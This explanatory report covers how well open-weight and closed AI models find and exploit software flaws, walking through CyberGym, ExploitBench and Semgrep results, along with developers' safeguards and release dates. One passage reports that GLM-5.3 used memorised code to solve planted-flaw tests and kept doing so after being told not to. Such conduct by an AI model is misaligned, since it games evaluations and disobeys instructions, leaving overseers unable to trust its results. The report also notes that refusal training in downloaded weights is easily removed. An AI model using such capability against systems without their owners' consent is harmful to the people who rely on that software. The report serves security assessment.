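# Open-weight AI models and software vulnerabilities: what they can find, how developers' safeguards differ, and what follows for security

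## What are open-weight models, software vulnerabilities and safeguards?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through services the developer controls, such as a chat app or an API (a paid connection for other people's programs). The US company Anthropic's Claude models are closed, as are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

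Both open-weight and closed models can now find serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to secure critical software, reported that one closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of such flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Open-weight models, which trail closed ones by some months, are one way that could happen. They also give the same abilities to the people who maintain and repair software.

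### From discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. Suppose several thousand public libraries keep their loan records in a program called Shelfmark, which has a bug that nobody has noticed. If a reader renews a book while the nightly backup is running, the program sometimes shows them somebody else's record, including the home address. This bug is a vulnerability, but most bugs are not. If Shelfmark printed due dates in the wrong font, for example, that bug wouldn't give anyone access to anything.

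Somebody finds the flaw by reading Shelfmark's code or by using the program in odd ways until something goes wrong. The flaw is a zero-day until the maintainers (the people who look after the code) fix it, whether or not they know about it. The name refers to the number of days they have had to deal with it. Anthropic uses the word a little more narrowly, for flaws that the developers did not previously know about. A flaw can remain a zero-day for many years. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years. It found another that had been in FFmpeg, a video component used in many other programs, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

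At first the finder only suspects a vulnerability, because a second check elsewhere in Shelfmark may keep the stray record off the screen. To find out, the finder sets up a private copy of the program, fills it with made-up readers and tries to bring up the wrong record. If the finder writes code that does this, it is an exploit, which means it uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect. An exploit that only crashes Shelfmark proves that something is wrong, but one that copies out every reader's address proves that data can be stolen and is far more useful to a thief. Evaluators of AI models grade exploits by strength in a similar way. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 16 separate marks, which range from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation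 (CAISI).

A well-meaning finder now writes to Shelfmark's maintainers in private and gives them time to repair the flaw before telling anyone else. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, reporting flaws to the maintainers and describing some publicly once a fix was out. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the description in April.

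Shelfmark's maintainers write a fix, also called a patch, and publish a new version on 1 March. The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known or already fixed but still present on systems that nobody has updated. The N stands for the number of days that have passed. Because Shelfmark's code is public, anyone can compare the old and new versions, see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. ExploitBench tests models in this position. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, it gives a model a vulnerable version and the patch, and the model has to build the strongest exploit it can.

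The libraries still have to install the update. Some do so overnight, but a small branch with one part-time technician doesn't install it until June. The time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it is called the patch gap. For the small branch it lasts three months, and its readers are probably in more danger during that time than they were in February, when hardly anyone knew the flaw existed.

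### Where defenders and attackers do the same work

Someone who wants to rob Shelfmark's users reads the same code, forms the same suspicion and tests it on the same sort of private copy. An observer could not tell this person from the well-meaning finder by the work alone. They act differently only after testing, when the attacker uses the exploit against a real library instead of reporting the flaw to the maintainers.

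After 1 March, the work of defenders and attackers overlaps again. A library's security staff compare the old and new versions to learn which of their machines are at risk and what a break-in would look like. An attacker makes the same comparison to write an exploit for the branches that have not updated. Repairing the code and installing the repair are defence, and running an exploit against a system without its owner's consent is an attack, but much of the skilled work in between could serve either purpose.

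In cybersecurity, "dual-use" means that a maintainer and a thief can make the same request and differ only in what they do with the answer. This makes refusal an awkward protection, because a model that refuses to look for flaws in order to stop thieves also fails maintainers. When CAISI tested how often models refuse malicious requests, it wrote 30 requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, which an actual attacker has no reason to do, because many cyber tasks would otherwise have been ambiguous.

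Anthropic argues that AI has sharply lowered the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws. If so, the steps that attackers and defenders share have become easier for both. But defenders must also get each flaw reported, repaired and the repair installed, and a model that is good at finding flaws does not by itself get repairs installed sooner.

### What publishing the weights changes

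A model's weights, also called parameters, are stored as a large file. GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. That is far too much for an ordinary home computer. CAISI downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers with data-centre chips. Anyone who wants to run the model must therefore pay for such hardware or for the services of a company that has it. When the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out, Willison (2026) found seven companies already offering the model through a single marketplace.

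Open-weight models have several benefits, some of which matter especially in security work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can host a model privately, so that no data goes back to its developer, and can adapt it to a particular task. They can also rely on it, because nobody else can change or retire their copy. A bank that may not show its code to outsiders can have the model search that code in-house. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made much the same case in *Public Safety*, a report written when Meta's Llama 2 was a standard example of an open model. It argued that firms could process sensitive data without sending it to another company, and could save money by fitting a model closely to its use.

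AISI tests models on long simulated attacks against practice networks, with an allowance of 100 million tokens (fragments of words, the unit in which providers charge). One run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so it may have paid different amounts.

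In exchange, the developer gives up control of the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban the accounts responsible, tighten a filter the day after someone gets round it and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to a copy on someone else's server. It may publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. AISI calls the loss of these options permanent, and NTIA had already concluded that nobody could feasibly reverse a release.

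On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for every customer. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). During the shutdown, on 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. No order could have a comparable effect on that model, because copies people had already downloaded would keep working even if Z.ai closed its own service and Hugging Face took down the page.

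Open-weight is also not quite the same as open-source, though news reports often use the terms interchangeably. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. Kimi K3's licence requires certain service businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially, once their group's revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Willison approved of Moonshot AI's consistent use of the term "open weight". The licence condition matters to hosting companies but probably wouldn't deter criminals.

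### Model-level and system-level safeguards

A model-level safeguard is a protection the developer trains into the weights. The main example is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A system-level safeguard is a protection the developer places around a hosted model, such as a request filter, monitoring or an account ban.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which shows how much can depend on the system around a model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, runs with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When a classifier detects a request in a guarded field, such as cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, replies instead of Fable 5. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. Mythos 5 has the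 cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Giving vetted users a more capable or less restricted model is called trusted access.

Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they sometimes catch harmless requests, although they are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Over-refusal occurs when a safeguard turns away a legitimate request, such as a defender's request to analyse an attack. If the safeguard is at the system level, a company can correct for over-refusal after launch by adjusting the classifier or admitting more people to trusted access.

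Downloading a model's weights gives the user its model-level safeguards but not its system-level ones. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets any refusal behavior Z.ai trained into it, but none of the filters or monitoring that Z.ai may run on its own service. To see how well safeguards work, CAISI therefore tested closed models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them, and open-weight models with none added, as they would be on a user's own server. CAISI warned that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results.

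Companies that host an open-weight model can add their own filters and monitoring, so a person who uses GLM-5.2 through such a company may well encounter system-level safeguards. Hosts don't have to add these safeguards, however, and a person who wants to avoid them can choose another host or run the model privately. Refusal training is built into the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

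### The models and their release dates

Developers of open-weight models often release them in two stages, first as a hosted service and later as downloadable weights. Until the weights are out, the model is for practical purposes closed. This explains why sources disagree about the release date of GLM-5.2. Z.ai opened it to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights on 16 June, as Willison recorded, and CAISI counts from the later date. For Kimi K3 the gap was eleven days. Fortune (2026) reported the unveiling on 16 July, and the weights followed on 27 July, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. On 23 October, Moonshot AI released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to paying users and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November.

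Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the meantime, it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Any estimate of this lag depends on the choice of date. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models before comparable abilities become available without the same safeguards.

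| Model | Developer | Release (2026) | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February | Closed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April, selected organisations only | Closed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April, as a preview | Open-weight |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June; Mythos 5 for selected users only | Closed |
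| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June hosted, 16 June weights | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July announced, 27 July weights | Open-weight |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August hosted, weights delayed | Open-weight, after a delay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October hosted, weights by 5 November | Open-weight |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Closed |

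## How well do open-weight models find software vulnerabilities?

On one widely used test, in which a model reads a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, the best open-weight models now do about as well as leading closed models from mid-2026. They have also helped find previously unreported flaws in real software. They do much worse when they have to search an application for missing permission checks with no hint of where those are. The best open-weight model finds about a quarter of them, while one closed model finds more than half. All of these results depend heavily on the hints a model gets, the software around it and sometimes its memory of the code.

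### What CyberGym asks of a model

A widely used test is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 1,507 old flaws from 188 software projects, taken from the records of OSS-Fuzz. This Google service continuously tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it crash. In the main task, the model receives the code from before the flaw was repaired, along with a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that makes the program crash. It can try repeatedly and see the result of each attempt.

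A computer scores the model's input by running it on the unrepaired program and the repaired one. The model succeeds only if the unrepaired program crashes and the repaired one doesn't. This shows that the input reached the flaw the repair removed, rather than some other one. Both programs contain sanitizers, built-in checks that stop a program with an error report when it misuses memory.

CyberGym has four levels, which differ in what the model receives.

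| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The unrepaired code |
| 1 (the main task) | The unrepaired code and a description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of level 1, plus a report of where in the code the program crashes |
| 3 | All of level 2, plus the repair and the repaired code |

Level 0 is the closest to discovering a zero-day, while level 3 resembles comparing the old and new versions of Shelfmark after 1 March. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the target flaws at level 0 and several times as many at level 3.

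The main reason is how much code the model has to search. Half of the programs have more than 387,000 lines of code, spread over more than 1,100 files. The median description is 24 words, but it can give the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, which removes most of the search. The median repair changes seven lines in a single file, so level 3 gives the model almost the exact location.

The scoring also lowers the results at level 0, where a model may look for any flaw but gets credit only for the one the testers had chosen. With less information, GPT-4.1 explored more widely and found slightly more flaws that were still present in the repaired versions, but these did not raise its score. Level 0 therefore understates a model's ability to discover flaws, while level 1 mostly measures its ability to reproduce a flaw that somebody has already found.

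CyberGym covers only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, which are mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that attribute more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory errors. But the test could not include Shelfmark's flaw, because it shows one reader another reader's address without causing a crash.

### GLM-5.3's score

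In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reported a best score of 11.9%. In a later version, the best score was 22.0%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5. In August 2026, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The best closed model in the card's table scored 83.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. An August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 83.3%, and Kimi K3 scored 80.0%.

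KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* attributed the 83.8% score to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's table lists it under Fable 5 "w/ fallback". Both use the same underlying model, though Fable 5's classifiers pass some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 78.1%. If the table's label is right, Opus 4.8 may have produced some of the answers, and Mythos 5, without the classifiers, might have scored higher.

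The lead of 0.7 percentage points is about ten tasks out of 1,507, from a single run. If the tasks are treated as independent, a score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the lead is too small to rank the two models. GLM-5.3's score still puts it in the same range as the leading closed models on this task. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them, and ExploitBench shows a much wider gap in exploitation.

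Z.ai calls the result "vulnerability discovery" but does not name a level. Level 1 is CyberGym's main task and the one Wang and colleagues use for their public leaderboard, so the 84.5% almost certainly measures how well GLM-5.3 reproduces flaws from a description.

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, with no time limit, in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. To stop the model from looking up the answer, Z.ai deleted the code's change history and blocked all websites except a few needed for installing tools. The card describes this harness only for GLM-5.3, so the closed models may have worked under different conditions.

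Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. The security company NSFOCUS ran GLM-5.2 in a system that follows the working methods of its attack-simulation team and reported 93.63% on level 1, compared with the 77.2% Z.ai reported for the same model. That 16-point gain is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the eight models in Z.ai's table. NSFOCUS has since reported 95.02% in a new run, which leaves very little room for the test to distinguish between strong systems. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers the whole process, from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

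### How much of the answer the model remembers

Models train on enormous amounts of public code, including many of the programs that testers use. To examine how this affects test results, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Reviewers then read records of the model's successful runs, with help from an AI agent. In roughly 80% of the runs they examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result.

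If a model has memorized the original version of a file, it can look for a planted flaw among the differences between that version and the one it is given. This helps in a test, but it wouldn't work on a flaw that had been in the code from the start, because every version in the model's training data would contain it.

In some runs the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so it would be wrong to count 80% of the model's successes as fake. The review cannot show how many runs would have failed without that code. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory does not necessarily inflate open-weight models' results more than closed models'.

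In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

CyberGym is open to the same problem, since all the flaws it uses are old and their repairs are public. A model trained in 2026 may well have seen the repaired code, and Z.ai's precautions against looking up answers don't remove what the model already knows. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on older flaws with results on 139 more recent ones, and found no strong effect. But they tested earlier models, which solved far fewer tasks, and the newest flaws date from April 2025. CAISI's results give a related reason for caution. It found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test made of tasks that the models could not have seen in training, though that test covered programming in general, not security flaws.

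### Flaws that nobody had published

A model is less likely to have memorized a flaw that has never been public. The security researcher Noah Lebovic tests models on ten scenarios based on unpublished flaws found by Lebovic's group. One of the flaws allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The model has a budget of 5 million or 25 million tokens, and it earns a perfect score on a scenario only if it finds and exploits the flaw without human help.

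GLM-5.1, an open-weight model older than GLM-5.2, did better on these scenarios than the closed Opus 4.6, according to dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. The title refers to an allegation that Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 partly on Opus 4.6's answers, which is known as distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that models made by unauthorised distillation may look comparable on selected benchmarks but do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic thinks this is no longer consistently true and cites GLM-5.1 as the counterexample.

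Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, tested models on ten scenarios that involved finding and exploiting software flaws. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.1, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could find and exploit more of the flaws than either could alone. If this holds more widely, scores for single models understate what someone can do with several open-weight models. However, ten scenarios is a small sample, and the scores don't measure finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

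In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular also tested GLM-5.2 on an open-ended search for flaws in real software. The model made credible but only partial progress. It did best on small, well-defined technical tasks.

### Z.ai's disclosure ledger

The largest claim about new flaws comes from Z.ai. When it launched GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that it says its GLM models found in 269 projects. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the oldest flaw dates from 1981 and that the average age is 26.6 years. The high average age suggests that the teams searched a lot of old code.

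Accounts differ on how serious the flaws are. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) described 1,097 of them as "medium-to-high severity", and Z.ai's launch post used the same words, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. But noze's *GLM-5.3*, based on the ledger as of 18 August, counts 1,097 flaws as "critical" or "high". Antipov reports that 107 were critical, which would leave 990 rated high. Z.ai thus seems to have used both descriptions, but "critical or high" is better supported because it comes from the ledger's categories.

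Outsiders can check very little of this so far. As of 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, which is normal while maintainers work on repairs. Neither number shows how many flaws maintainers have confirmed or fixed. Maintainers may be repairing an embargoed flaw or may not have looked at it yet, and a disclosed flaw may still be unrepaired.

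Anthropic does publish, in its ledger, how many of the vulnerabilities it reports have been patched. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, after human review, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The 5,087 can't be compared with Z.ai's 53, because Anthropic counts a flaw as disclosed once the maintainers have received the report, whereas Z.ai's figure apparently covers flaws whose details are public.

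Human specialists also contributed to the findings in Z.ai's ledger. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted another 325. The ledger is evidence of what specialists can find with GLM models, but it doesn't include how many false leads they had to discard, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to repeat the work.

### From crashes to confirmed flaws

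In the CyberGym paper, models trying to reproduce known flaws also produced 759 inputs that crashed programs whose maintainers had already fixed the target flaw. Those crashes eventually led to nine confirmed zero-days. That is about 84 crashes per zero-day, which makes the method look very wasteful.

The researchers first reran the 759 inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. Human reviewers examined only those 35 and found the nine zero-days among them, about one for every four crashes reviewed.

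Wang and colleagues also ran open-ended searches, similar to level 0, on current versions of 431 projects. A run with GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and seven zero-days, and another run produced 56 crashes and 22 zero-days. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 25 zero-days from these searches.

The table below shows what these numbers would mean for reviewers who spend half an hour on each crash, a figure used only for illustration. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, but a reviewer who already has an input that crashes the program starts with an advantage.

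| Crashes for people to review | Number | Zero-days | Crashes per zero-day | Total hours | Hours per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on repaired versions | 759 | 9 | 84 | 380 | 42 |
| Only those that also crash the latest version | 35 | 9 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| Open-ended search with GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 | 2.3 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Second open-ended search | 56 | 22 | 2.5 | 28 | 1.3 |

The automatic check saves about 362 hours of review, or nine working weeks for one person. It works because a computer can easily recognise a crash. Someone would still have to report and fix each flaw. Maintainers would need 1,218 hours just to confirm the 2,436 findings in Z.ai's ledger, even at half an hour each.

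### Flaws that crash nothing

Many serious flaws give a computer no such signal. Suppose Shelfmark's website numbers its loan records and doesn't check whose record 4117 is before showing it to any reader who asks for it. Every line of the program does what its author intended, but the program lacks a necessary check. Finding the flaw requires working out who should be allowed to see which records. Security researchers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

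Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tests models on flaws of this kind in real open-source applications. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had scored 39% and Claude Code 32%. The score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's reports that are real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the model reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

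F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An ordinary average of precision and recall would overstate a model's performance when one is much higher than the other. In a later run, GLM-5.3 had a precision of 81.6% and a recall of 13.9%. Their average is almost 48%, but F1 is only 23.8%. In an application with 100 flaws of the type tested, a model with these figures would find 14, miss 86 and raise about three false alarms.

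Semgrep cautioned that its June result came from "one task, one dataset, one run". Claude Code's 32% lies between the 37% it scored with Opus 4.6 and the 28% it scored with newer versions of Opus, so GLM-5.2 was only two points ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was also not representative of open-weight models in general, since the next best, MiniMax M3, scored 23%.

The lead looks weaker still after August, when Semgrep published another run of the benchmark in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

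| Model | Open or closed | F1 | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 65.6% | 74.1% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 36.9% | 76.3% | 24.4% | $0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 36.4% | 80.0% | 23.5% | $0.66 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 26.8% | 82.6% | 16.0% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 23.8% | 81.6% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
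| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 23.6% | 68.0% | 14.3% | $1.04 |

GLM-5.2's score had dropped from 39% to 26.8%, a bigger change than its lead over Claude Code in June. Semgrep says that results on this task vary from run to run, and it had not yet established whether GLM-5.3 is worse at it than GLM-5.2. Opus 5's lead is far too large to be explained by run-to-run variation. The ranking also differs from CyberGym's, where GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by 4.5 points. Being good at triggering memory errors from a description evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing a missing check.

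Low recall matters less if a model finds different flaws each time, because the user can run it again. To test this for *Grounded or Gamed*, Semgrep had each model scan the same application, which had 27 known flaws, five times. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both found about 14% of the flaws in an average scan. Over all five scans, GLM-5.2 found about six different flaws and Opus 4.8 found about four, because Opus 4.8 mostly found the same ones again. Repeated scans with a cheap, inconsistent model can therefore be worth the money, although GLM-5.2 still missed about 21 of the 27 flaws.

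### What the harness adds

Semgrep wanted to learn how much of a model's success is due to the harness. Its own harness first lists the places where an application accepts requests, then directs the model to each one. GPT-5.5 scored 61% with this harness in June. In OpenAI's own coding tool, without the list, it scored 20%. Semgrep concluded that the harness mattered more than the model, though it sells a harness and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But in August Opus 5 reached 65.6% with only a guided prompt, so a newer model can apparently do much of the harness's work itself.

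Vincenzo Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* reached a similar conclusion from a comparison that did not include a scanning product. Open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap. The exception was GLM-5.1, which matched Opus throughout. Lebovic's scenarios had produced similar results.

GLM-5.1 did better than GLM-5, although both have the same base model. They differ in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Iozzo found that post-training mattered more than the model's architecture. Z.ai also attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, and reports that cybersecurity ability grew faster than it expected. A developer can evidently make a model much better at this work without building a new one.

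Even a small model can be useful with enough help from a harness. For *Beyond Fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs ran a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on a Mac laptop, so that no source code left the machine. The model has 35 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GLM-5.2's total, and uses about 3 billion at a time. On a financial app and a voting app, it produced about as many findings as GLM-5 and Opus 4.6, including some that the larger models missed. SRLabs stresses that this required the right harness. A similar number of findings also does not mean that equally many were correct or serious.

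## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones on offensive tasks?

On most tests of offensive skill from 2026, the best open-weight model does about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. These tests require the model to build exploits or attack a practice network, not just find flaws. Estimates of the lag vary with the test and the dates used. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro could match a closed model from June at attacking small simulated networks. By then, two newer OpenAI models had succeeded on a harder network where both Kimi and the June model failed.

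### Why exploits get a separate score

An input that crashes Shelfmark proves that the program has a flaw. Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept, and maintainers usually need nothing more to start on a repair. To steal readers' addresses, a thief must also control what the program does after the flaw is triggered, and modern software has defences designed to prevent that.

CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models, gives full marks for triggering a crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that such tests can't show whether an attacker could use a flaw to cause harm. In May, they compared models on harder tests. Every model they looked at could trigger the flaws in ExploitBench, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further. A single score for triggering and exploiting flaws would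 have hidden most of the difference between the models.

### How ExploitBench and ExploitGym keep score

The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in V8, which is part of Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, and desktop programs such as Slack and Discord. Each flaw has 16 capability flags, which a model earns by showing that its exploit can do particular things. The highest flag is for arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses and, in a browser, is like taking over an entire tab.

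A computer awards the flags, with no human or AI judge. It checks the lower flags by comparing what happens on the vulnerable and repaired versions. For the higher flags, it reruns the exploit under varied conditions, so an exploit tailored to a single run doesn't pass. In the standard set-up, each model has 300 turns per flaw. One variant adds prompts that urge a model to continue if it stops early.

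The US government's CAISI reports the result as a percentage:

score = flags captured ÷ flags available × 100

This score counts every flag equally, which can mislead. A model that earns eight of the 16 flags on every flaw scores 50%, as does one that earns all 16 on half the flaws and none on the rest. But the first never completes an exploit, while the second completes about 20. The overall score is therefore best read alongside how often a model reached arbitrary code execution.

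ExploitGym, a follow-up to CyberGym, is broader and stricter. It has 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and the open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz tests. A model has two hours to run code with unauthorised privileges on a target machine and use them to retrieve a secret that the test generates for that attempt. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw. In the main version, the researchers switch off some of the software's defences.

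Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%), according to Cheng and colleagues, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 (1.7%). The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through some other flaw also count. Anthropic released the two models only two months apart, so a two-month lag can mean a tenfold difference in completed exploits, depending on its timing.

### ExploitBench scores for open-weight models

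In July, CAISI ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and three closed models. It turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores.

| Model | Open or closed | Flags captured | Average per flaw, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 6.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 9.2 |

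The averages in the last column assume that all 16 flags were available for every flaw. CAISI puts the margin of error on each score at about one point, so GLM-5.2's deficit is real. CAISI also tested the models on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, a much smaller gap than on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 did best with 70.5%, ahead of Mythos Preview with 65.6%, so which closed model leads depends on the kind of offensive task.

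Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and could do a good part of the work of exploiting a flaw, but could not complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Their average score was 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a news aggregator's summary.

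The joint assessment listed GLM-5.2 at 24%, although CAISI had published 21.4% for the same model and test two weeks earlier, and it didn't explain the change. A difference of two or three percentage points between publications therefore means little, but Kimi K3 trails the leading closed models by far more than that.

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later, and Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4%. If that figure is comparable with CAISI's, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score and came close to Mythos Preview's, but was still about 22 points behind the leading closed models of July. On CyberGym, it was level with such models. This difference is consistent with Z.ai's view that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The comparison is rough because Z.ai ran the test itself and the harness can change a score considerably.

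### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, a model it had considered too dangerous for general release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models can build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview.

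If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, so both failed about seven times out of eight. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if the attempts are treated as independent, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. The results support the word "nears" in the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, but can't establish which model is better.

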